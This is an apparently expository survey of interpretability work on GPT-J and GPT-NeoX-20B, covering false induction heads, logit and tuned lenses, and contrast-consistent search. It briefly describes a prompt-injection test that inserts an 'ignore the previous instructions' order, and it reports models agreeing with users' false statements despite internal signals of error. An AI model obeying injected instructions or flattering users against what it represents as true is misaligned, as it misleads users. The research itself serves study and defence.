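An attention block consists of several parallel heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. Researchers had already described *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with false labels, and called them *false induction heads*.

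In the toy task, suppose the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet. A false induction head has three properties. It attends to labels, it attends mostly to the labels of items in the same class as beet, and it raises the probability of the labels it attends to. The first two properties go into a prefix-matching score:

$$\mathrm{PM} = A_{\text{same}} - \frac{A_{\text{other}}}{K-1}.$$

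$A_{\text{same}}$ is the total attention to labels of same-class examples, $A_{\text{other}}$ is the total to the remaining labels, and $K$ is the number of labels. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the vegetables' labels and 0.2 on the others scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced prompt scores zero.

In all three models, the scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. This makes sense because such a head can't pick out the other vegetables until the hidden states at those positions represent them as vegetables.

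To test causation, Halawi and colleagues took the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of all its heads, and set their outputs to zero. On the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap between correct and permuted labels by a little over 38% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had much less effect, ranging from widening the gap by 11% to narrowing it by 23%. The researchers chose the heads using a task about vegetables and sports, so the heads' effect on film reviews and news stories is good evidence that the mechanism is general.

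The 38% average can mislead because it gives small gaps the same weight as large ones. On RTE, removing the heads closed 95% of a gap of only 6.2 points, while on SICK it closed 15% of a gap of 36.6 points. The reduction was only 15% for half-correct labels and 13% for random ones. Most of the effect of false examples therefore remains after the heads are removed. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that setting a head to zero may do damage by producing hidden states unlike any the model normally has. Replacing the head's output with its average would be a less disruptive test.

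They checked the third property by applying the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The lens's normalisation step rescales each head's small output as if it were a whole hidden state, so the 6.5 is good evidence of the direction of the heads' effect on the final logits but overstates its size.

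All of the head removals were on GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX-20B, deleting every attention block after layer 32 leaves the gap at 16.4 points, but heads with high scores begin to appear about 20 layers earlier, so this deletion doesn't test their effect. It is still unknown whether false induction heads cause the larger model's errors.

An experiment on newer models suggests that models do more than copy a single false label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples labeled with assorted nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42–67% of their probability on the prompt's nonsense words together and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer. No single wrong label dominated the prompt, so Liu argues that models retrieve the whole set of labels. However, attention heads that each copy from several labels at once could produce a similar spread.

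### Other misleading prompts

Early exit did help GPT-NeoX-20B in a preliminary test of prompt injection, where someone slips a hostile instruction into the input. Halawi and colleagues inserted an order to ignore the previous instructions and output "NONE". On the eight tasks they tried, decoding after layer 20 worked better than running the whole model. The lens can therefore work on this model, despite its weak result with false labels. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the false-label experiment with the tuned lens on models that included BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and other researchers used early exit as a baseline for truth probes.

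Liu reports a much sharper version of overthinking in Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt labels all eight examples "cat" and then describes a dog. At layers 9 to 11 the logit lens ranks "dog" above "cat" almost 100% of the time, and by layer 14 it never does. But a lens that ranked "dog" higher at layers 9 to 11 whatever the input would also score 100% there, because the score counts only items whose right answer is "dog". With balanced labels, the score also starts near 100% and ends at 49%, about chance. Calibration, as Halawi and colleagues used it, guards against this kind of bias toward one label.

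Liu's stronger evidence comes from an intervention on Pythia-1B, a later EleutherAI model. Copying the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correctly labelled examples into a run with falsely labelled ones raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correctly labelled run. This shows that attention in those layers carries the effect of the examples, as in GPT-J, but it does not show that the right answer was present beforehand.

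A model can also have an internal conflict when the lens signal is weak. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied models that agree with a user's false statement. A mid-layer peak in the logit-lens signal shrank from 127% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to zero in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Intervening on the heads that carry a "this is wrong" signal still changed the behaviour of models at the 70-billion scale. In the small Gemma model, silencing those heads raised agreement with false statements from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The lens may likewise have missed a conflict in GPT-NeoX-20B, where the result was flat, but nobody has shown this.

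The last layers can also correct a wrong answer that the middle layers favour, as *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes for some items. In the Qwen2.5 family, alignment training made models with 3 billion or more parameters more dependent on these late corrections. Early exit would skip the corrections, so it isn't a general way to get more truthful answers.

### When the examples are the only source of the answer

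In most of the tasks that Halawi and colleagues used, a model can use what it learned in training to help find the right answer. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) removed that possibility with two tasks in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. One replaces an arithmetic operator with a question mark. The prompt gives 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and the model has to work out 6 ? 3. Three examples show addition and one shows subtraction. The other task maps invented words to colours and objects. Without examples, the four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they tested did little better than chance on the operator task and almost always failed on the invented words.

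One false example among four to eight lowered the models' accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case. When the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the false rule 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues then applied linear probes and the logit lens to the models. The probes detected the correct rule and the false rule together, most clearly in the early and middle layers. With the logit lens, both rules had almost no probability until late in the network, where they rose together. In one set of readings, the last layer's probabilities were 39% for the correct rule and 22% for the false one, compared with 53% and 0% when all the examples were correct. From this they propose two phases, in which the conflict arises in the early and middle layers and the late layers resolve it, sometimes wrongly.

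The probe result is weaker than it may sound, because each probe learned to detect whether a rule appears anywhere in the examples, even in just one of four, and the false rule does appear in the prompt. The probe would give the same reading if the model had detected the odd example but was not going to use it.

Unlike GPT-J's, these lens readings have no stage at which the right answer appears alone before a wrong one replaces it. This supports the view that the right answers in GPT-J's middle layers came from associations it had learned in training, since the middle layers show no answer here, where training doesn't supply one.

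Jiao and colleagues also identified heads for each phase, which they call vulnerability heads and susceptible heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions in the prompt and change their output sharply when the example there is false. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, lower their support for the correct rule when a false example appears. Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B improved its accuracy under conflict by a relative 11%, and removing five susceptible heads from Qwen3-0.6B improved that model's accuracy by 10%. Removing random heads made the models worse. These were the best results. Removing five vulnerability heads from the same Llama model had no effect, and no removal improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%.

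## December 2022: a search for truth without labels, with GPT-J among six models

The logit lens can only show what a hidden state would contribute to the next word. In December 2022 Burns and colleagues published a way of reading hidden states that ignores the output stage. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels to rate one of two opposite answers to a question as very likely true and the other as very likely false. They tested it on six models, and GPT-J was the only one that works purely by continuing a text. On GPT-J the probe was almost six percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, but it recovered less than half of what a probe trained with labels did from the same hidden states.

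### Contrast pairs

The method starts from questions with two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?". The researcher writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For a film review, the two endings are "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the researcher does not need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the hidden state at the last token of each. GPT-J's attention only reaches backwards, so only the last token's state can reflect both the question and the complete answer.

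The two states in a pair differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A search for opposites would find the last word first. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

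Here $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ are the hidden states for the two versions of question $i$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two averages.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the last word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and one for whether the text is true (1 if true, −1 if false).

| Question | Answer | Hidden state | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
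| Are cats mammals? | No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? | Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe trained on the original states could use the first number alone, giving every pair confident, opposite probabilities and answering "Yes" to every question. After the subtraction, the first number is always zero, so only the second can separate the halves of a pair.

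In a real model, the subtraction removes only the average effect of the last word. If "Yes" changes the hidden state differently after different kinds of question, part of that difference remains. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they found this less important than removing the averages.

### The loss

A linear probe reads each normalised state:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b).$$

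Its output is meant to be the probability that text $x$ is true. Write $p^+$ for the probability of the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for that of the "No" text. Since exactly one of them is true, the two should add up to 1, and the *consistency loss* penalises any departure from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2.$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 every time. The *confidence loss* therefore pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero:

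$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all pairs. For a pair with $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The table compares this pair with others.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
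| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss alone would also have a useless solution, calling every text false. With both losses, a probe that gives every text the same probability has a combined loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches when that probability is 0.4.

Training starts from a random direction and makes 1,000 passes through the data. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates of "Yes" that the pair provides:

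$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\big).$$

For the pair above this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

### Which side is true

The first two rows of the table have the same loss. A probe that gives high probabilities to false texts and low ones to true texts therefore does as well in training as one that gets everything right. CCS sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true.

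Burns and colleagues computed accuracy under both labellings of each test set and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels to make one yes-or-no choice, so no score can fall below 50%. On 400 test questions, coin flips scored this way would average about 52%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* later showed that untrained probes can do much better than coin flips.

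Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to decide, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that the probe assigns the joined statement to is then the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate compound statements, and Burns later worried that the open models of the time might be too bad at them. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. The original scoring rule has nevertheless persisted, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still scores CCS on the better of the two labellings.

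### Results on GPT-J

The other five models were T5, UnifiedQA and T0, which have an encoder and a decoder, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have only an encoder. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training in question answering. The ten datasets cover sentiment (IMDB and Amazon reviews), topic (AG News and DBpedia), inference (RTE and QNLI), story completion (COPA and Story Cloze), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and physical common sense (PIQA). Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each, or 500 from COPA, split evenly between the two answers. They trained on 60% and tested on the rest, using about nine prompt wordings per dataset. Unless they state otherwise, the hidden states come from the last token in the last layer.

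They compared CCS with two baselines. In the zero-shot test, the model gets the question without worked examples, and its answer is the label to which it gives the higher probability. Calibration then shifts the threshold so that each label is chosen half the time. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the hidden states of both halves of each pair, is the ceiling. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across prompt wordings in brackets.

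| Method | GPT-J | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.2 (5.2) | 76.8 (9.6) |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 56.0 (5.2) | 80.4 (7.1) |
| CCS, one probe per dataset | 61.7 (2.5) | 82.1 (2.7) |
| CCS, one probe for all datasets | 62.1 (2.3) | 84.8 (2.6) |
| Logistic regression with labels | 78.1 (2.3) | 89.8 (1.9) |

Guessing scores 50%, so the ceiling for GPT-J is 28.1 points above chance. CCS scores 11.7 points above chance on GPT-J, which is 42% of the way to the ceiling. On UnifiedQA it scores 32.1 points above chance out of a possible 39.8, or 81%. Calibrated zero-shot answers get 76% of the way to the ceiling on UnifiedQA but only 21% on GPT-J. CCS therefore gets twice as far above chance as calibrated zero-shot on GPT-J, but it still answers 38% of questions wrong.

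GPT-J's gain of 5.7 points over calibrated zero-shot is too large to be sampling noise, because Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points. The comparison favours CCS, though, because CCS is scored on the better of two opposite labellings and zero-shot is not. This may also contribute to CCS's smaller spread across prompts, since it keeps accuracy from falling below 50%, and GPT-J is close enough to chance for that to raise its worst scores.

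Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same last-layer states that CCS uses, gets 78% of the answers right. CCS therefore fails on GPT-J largely because its search doesn't find information that the states contain. However, 78% may be somewhat too high as an upper limit for CCS, because a probe trained with labels can also learn what a dataset counts as correct, such as how strict RTE is about whether one sentence implies another. GPT-J need not have represented this as truth.

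The paper's headline result is that CCS averages 71.2% accuracy, four points above calibrated zero-shot at 67.2%. The average covers five models, because Burns and colleagues excluded T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The gains vary widely, as CCS adds 12.7 points on T5, 5.7 on GPT-J, 2.2 on DeBERTa and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, but loses 2.2 on RoBERTa. T5 accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain, and without it the average gain would be under two points. GPT-J improves the second most, but it has the lowest accuracy of the five with both zero-shot and CCS.

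### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that drop the loss and keep the contrast pairs. Both belong to what they call contrastive representation clustering. For each question they take the difference between the two normalised states,

$$c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-),$$

and look for a direction that splits these differences into two groups.

The simpler version splits the differences at zero along their top principal component, the direction in which they vary most. It scores 60.8% on GPT-J. One weakness is that variation along a direction depends on scale. A network could stretch one direction and compensate in later layers without changing its behavior.

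The second version, bimodal salience search, avoids this by minimising a ratio:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i : \theta^{\top}c_i < 0\} + \mathrm{var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i : \theta^{\top}c_i \ge 0\}}{\mathrm{var}\{\theta^{\top}c_i\}}.$$

The ratio is small when the values form two tight groups far apart. It is about 0.02 for four questions with values of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and 0.4 for values of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Bimodal salience search scores 61.9% on GPT-J, slightly above CCS.

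In the first version of the paper, Burns and colleagues reported 59.9% and 60.7% for the two clustering methods on GPT-J, and the same 61.7% for CCS. At that stage, their code added an end-of-text token to GPT-J's inputs, which *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists as an error.

The near-tie makes sense because a probe with a low CCS loss must put the two halves of each pair far apart on opposite sides. The differences between the halves then form two clusters, one well above zero and one well below it. Burns himself later described CCS as an unsupervised clustering method. On GPT-J, therefore, the results seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs and the subtraction of averages, and little on the particular loss.

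Burns and colleagues conclude from the clustering results that truth is a salient feature, meaning one that is easy to find. CCS also often did well with few training pairs, and sometimes with only one, which supports this conclusion. But for that test they trained on the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that wording requires labels.

Clustering finds whatever divides the pairs most clearly. If something other than truth divides them most clearly, these methods will probably find that instead. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any two-valued feature should satisfy the consistency property.

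### The misleading prefix

The abstract reports that CCS stays accurate even when a prompt leads the model to give wrong answers. To test this, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should answer the real question wrongly, even if it represents the right answer.

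The prefix lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It hardly affected most of the other models. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%, and its CCS accuracy fell from 61.7% to 61.2%, so the lead of CCS shrank from 5.7 points to 2.0. Because the prefix did not lower GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy, this test cannot show whether CCS would recover right answers when GPT-J gives wrong ones.

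Even for UnifiedQA, the cause of the drop is uncertain. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the prefix was unlike the model's usual input, rather than because the model was imitating falsehoods. They offer some evidence that it was imitating them. On film reviews, the prefix made "positive" and "negative" less probable, and many of the most probable tokens were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. But that would also happen if the model were copying the form of the answers, whether or not they were false.

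The false labels that Halawi and colleagues used did lower GPT-J's accuracy, so they would have been a harder test for the model. Burns and colleagues did not try CCS on prompts with false labels.

Later work casts doubt on whether CCS is robust to context in general. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs scored at least 90% on generic questions with no prior conversation. After longer conversations, the same probes often did worse than chance, even on generic factual questions. Choosing the better of two labellings separately for each test would have hidden this reversal.

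### Other tasks and other layers

A probe trained on one dataset might pick up something peculiar to that dataset. To check, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including tasks with different answer words. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have a single truth-related representation that serves many tasks and may be especially pronounced on easy ones like sentiment.

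The transfer charts in the main text are for UnifiedQA, T0 and DeBERTa, with GPT-J's in an appendix. The most useful comparison for GPT-J is in the results table above, where a single probe trained on all ten datasets scored 62.1%, against 61.7% for ten separate probes. Using one direction for all the datasets therefore didn't lower average accuracy. But a direction that scored 90% on the two sentiment datasets and 55% on the other eight would also average 62%, and few people would call that a general representation of truth. The transfer tests also normalise each dataset separately, so the probe needs a batch of questions from a new task before it can classify any of them.

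Burns and colleagues next asked whether CCS merely recovers what the model is about to output. If so, it should work best in the last layer, but in T5 and UnifiedQA it worked better in the middle of the network. Similarly, the misleading prefix did not lower CCS's accuracy on the states of UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but lowered it from 81.0% to 73.5% on the states of the decoder, which produces the output.

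GPT-J has no separate encoder, and the evidence from its layers is weaker. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* says the appendix chart shows accuracy only very slightly higher in the middle of the network. One might have expected a larger difference, because at the last token the final layer prepares a prediction of what comes after the proposed answer. Whether the answer was true matters there only if it changes what is likely to follow.

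The clearest evidence that CCS can go beyond the model's output comes from DeBERTa. Burns and colleagues used a version trained only to fill in masked words and moved the answer word to the middle of the prompt, so that the output at the last token would carry little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, while a method based on the output at that token reached 71.6%.

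*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that the accuracy of CCS still varies a lot between layers on newer models. Even at its best layer, CCS scored 67% on the mathematics test GSM8K and 63% on TruthfulQA, while a newer unsupervised method scored 77% and 91%.

### How many truth-like features?

High accuracy on questions that people can answer doesn't show what the direction represents. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS requires a model that can judge whether a text is true and does so while reading it, and that it is unclear when this happens. Burns made a broader case for the approach alongside the paper, mainly with future models in mind.

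True text is usually followed by more true text, so tracking whether the text so far is true helps a model predict what comes next. Networks often represent such useful features as directions in their activations. Truth also obeys logic, so a search without labels can look for a feature that does the same. Because the search does not depend on human judgement, it might work as well on questions that no human can answer as on easy ones.

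Such a search could still find a feature that tracks what a person would say is true instead of what is true. That feature would also satisfy both losses, since people rarely accept both a statement and its negation. The ELK report describes the same problem with its human simulator.

Burns answered that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features. On an ordinary question, it may help the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think it is, but it would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. If there are only a few such features, researchers could repeat the search, each time requiring a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, until they had found every candidate. They would then need little extra information to pick out the model's own beliefs. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to choose among eight candidates,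 and ten are enough to choose among 1,024.

Very hard questions might supply those facts. If the model can answer a question that no human can, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

Readers raised two objections. One was that people are sometimes confident and wrong, especially when something has deceived them. In the ELK report's example, anyone watching the doctored camera picture would confidently say that the diamond was still there. The human feature would show as much confidence as the model's own belief, so the proposed test could not distinguish the two.

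The other objection is that the list may be very long. Suppose a model stores each of three unrelated facts along its own axis, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can treat either end of each axis as true, and it will always give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. That makes eight perfectly consistent probes, only one of which is right about all three facts. With 100 facts there would be $2^{100}$. Real models probably don't store facts so neatly, but they may well represent groups of claims, such as those one political party accepts and another rejects, and the number of combinations of groups grows in the same way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions CCS imposes.

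Burns was more cautious about existing models than about future ones. He guessed that existing models might represent roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more, and in a later exchange he still doubted that they had "beliefs" in any deep sense. He also noted that CCS seemed less reliable on models like GPT-J, for reasons he did not understand well. If his guess is right, even a perfect search of GPT-J's hidden states would find human opinion, which would be hard to distinguish from truth on the paper's ten datasets because people supplied the answers.

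## March 2023: the tuned lens on GPT-NeoX-20B and its relatives

In March 2023, three months after Burns and colleagues bypassed the model's output stage, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which keeps that stage and corrects the hidden states that go into it. For each layer, a small trained map converts the hidden state into the form the unembedding takes as input. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer. That comparison is the paper's only result on GPT-NeoX-20B. Its other results come from smaller models, none of them GPT-J.

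Many of the other experiments used Pythia, a suite of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model on the same public data in the same order. The Pythia models share GPT-NeoX-20B's architecture, training data and code, so they are its closest relatives.

### Why zero is a poor substitute

The logit lens substitutes zero for everything the later layers add. If those layers add much the same large vector to every hidden state, the average of what they add would be a better substitute than zero.

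Another problem comes from a few numbers in the hidden state that vary far more than the rest, which researchers call rogue dimensions. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall spread, so one huge number shrinks all the others. For example, adding one number of size 1,000 to a state with 5,000 numbers of size 1 makes those 5,000 about 14 times smaller after normalisation. A rogue dimension at a layer can therefore greatly change the lens reading there.

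Belrose and colleagues also found that hidden states change their overall shape with depth. For each layer of Pythia 12B they computed a covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. They compared the tables $C_i$ and $C_j$ of two layers with a cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\langle C_i, C_j\rangle_F}{\|C_i\|_F\,\|C_j\|_F},$$

which treats each table as one long vector. The two rogue dimensions dominated the result. With them removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. Belrose and colleagues call this *representational drift*: the same feature may lie along different directions at different depths. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the software, describes the representations as rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer.

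Covariance is indirect evidence of drift, because two layers could have the same covariance and still store different features along each direction. But the logit lens's failures on other models also suggest a problem with its coordinates. On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on the smallest of Meta's OPT models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

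### Building the translator

The first correction replaces zero with a vector $b_l$, which training chooses separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l).$$

This handles a constant offset but not drift. The second correction multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_l$, which can rotate and stretch it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

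The matrix and the vector together are the translator for layer $l$. The normalisation and the unembedding stay as they are in the model.

The toy model with an offset shows what each part does. Its unembedding columns are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "London" and (−1, 0) for "the". After layer 2, the prompt about France has the state (−2, 0.2), and layer 3 adds (3.5, 1.3). Suppose that a matching prompt about England has the state (−2, −0.2), and that layer 3 adds (3.5, −1.3). The average addition is (3.5, 0), which can serve as the bias vector. A matrix that multiplies the second number by 7.5 then turns ±0.2 into the final ±1.5. For the prompt about France, the three lenses give:

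| Lens after layer 2 | Vector decoded | Paris, London, the |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−2, 0.2) | 2%, 1%, 96% |
| With the bias vector | (1.5, 0.2) | 58%, 39%, 2% |
| With the bias vector and the matrix | (1.5, 1.5) | 94%, 5%, 1% |

The bias vector removes the false preference for "the". The matrix reproduces the model's final answer before layer 3 has run, because the small second number already indicates which city the model will output. The 94% therefore measures how well the final answer can be predicted from the state after layer 2, not how strongly the model already favors Paris.

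A translator handles one position at a time, so a sensible reading from the tuned lens comes only from that position's own hidden state. The variant that keeps the model's last block can also draw on other positions through attention.

### Training and cost

Training adjusts each translator so that its prediction comes close to the model's final one. Over many positions it minimises the average of

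$$D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big),$$

where $p$ is the final layer's distribution. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, because one predictor learns from another's full set of probabilities.

A translator trained to predict the actual next word could lower its loss by learning facts about text that the model never learned, and the lens would make the model look better informed than it is. Training the translator to copy the final layer's output removes that incentive, but the translator can still learn to predict what the later layers will compute, as the matrix in the toy model does.

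Each translator starts as the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, a total of about 66 million tokens, or roughly 0.014% of the text that GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained the translators on text from the model's validation set, which for GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia is part of the Pile. They tested them on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens.

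Each translator for GPT-NeoX-20B has a matrix of 6,144 × 6,144 numbers and a vector of 6,144, for a total of 37,754,880 parameters. A set of 44 has about 1.66 billion, or 8% of the model's size. The alternative is to train a new unembedding for every layer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each unembedding would need about 307 million parameters, eight times as many as a translator, and 44 of them would be two thirds as large as the model. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also needed many more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity.

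They report that their code trains a full set of translators in under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. In *pythia-6.9b-deduped*, their co-author levmckinney (2023) logged six hours of training for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on two A100 GPUs, which are faster. That is about 12 GPU-hours, compared with under eight on the A40s. The compute needed depends on the model and the set-up, but it is small in both cases.

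### Perplexity on GPT-NeoX-20B

Belrose and colleagues plotted the perplexity of both lenses at each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout, and its curves for the different models were closer together than the logit lens's. The paper does not include a table of these values.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" left out the last block of GPT-NeoX-20B for both lenses, so the result does not depend on that block. It kept the last block for GPT-Neo. On the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, it tested both lenses with and without the block. The tuned lens was better each time, which shows that a translator does more than replace the last block.

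The tuned lens is almost guaranteed to have lower perplexity than the logit lens, because each translator starts out equivalent to the logit lens and is trained to improve on it. Even if a hidden state contains nothing useful, a translator can learn to predict the same mix of common words every time, which limits how high its perplexity can get. The logit lens can't make this adjustment, so confident wrong predictions can greatly raise its perplexity. The result on GPT-NeoX-20B therefore shows that the tuned lens is the better predictor, but not that every early layer contains meaningful information about the next word.

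The closer agreement between models is more informative, because the tuned lens is not trained to produce it. It suggests that much of the variation in logit lens readings came from the coordinates each model used, and less from differences in what the models had computed by a given layer. Part of the agreement may still come from the fixed guess, which would be similar for all models trained on the Pile.

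*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the comparison on Mamba and RWKV, which process text one token at a time and update a running memory instead of using standard attention. All the models were trained on the Pile. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity at every layer, which fell steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, it decoded the input tokens, so a trained lens does not always turn an early state into a plausible next word.

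Whether the improvement matters depends on the purpose. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with tuned lenses and found no sign that this significantly affected its results, though it checked only a single training run and 100 test prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found a larger difference in experiments that inject a vector into one layer to help the model reach an answer. On GPT-2, the logit lens's readings pointed to an effective layer. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, however, they rose until the last layer, while the readings from trained lenses peaked at or next to the layer where the injection worked best.

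### Why predictions improve layer by layer

The steady fall in perplexity fits a view of the transformer as making a rough prediction and then revising it. If $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the loss from decoding a hidden state $h$ directly, a first-order approximation gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a layer's addition has any component in the opposite direction, its term is negative and it lowers the loss.

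Belrose and colleagues measured this on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the addition and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines were small, at most 0.05 in magnitude, but 95% of random vector pairs of the same length had cosines above −0.0006. Each layer therefore moves the state a little towards a better prediction, though most of what it adds does not immediately improve the prediction. That part could prepare something for later layers, which a next-token lens would not show.

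They also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time. Deleting the first layer did serious damage, but deleting any other barely changed the perplexity. This is consistent with the large change after the first layer that nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. It also helps explain why a simple translator can stand in for later layers, since no single later layer is essential to the average prediction.

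Belrose and colleagues applied each Pythia 12B translator to layers it wasn't trained on and measured how much the loss rose. The increase was generally small for nearby layers and larger for layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between loss increase and covariance similarity was −0.78). This is better evidence of drift than the covariances alone, because it tests whether a translator trained on one layer can still decode another.

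Fine-tuning changed the representations even less. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well on it as a lens trained on Vicuna. Using the LLaMA lens raised the divergence from Vicuna's final prediction by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text, and made no significant difference on a set of conversations.

### Bias and predictable updates

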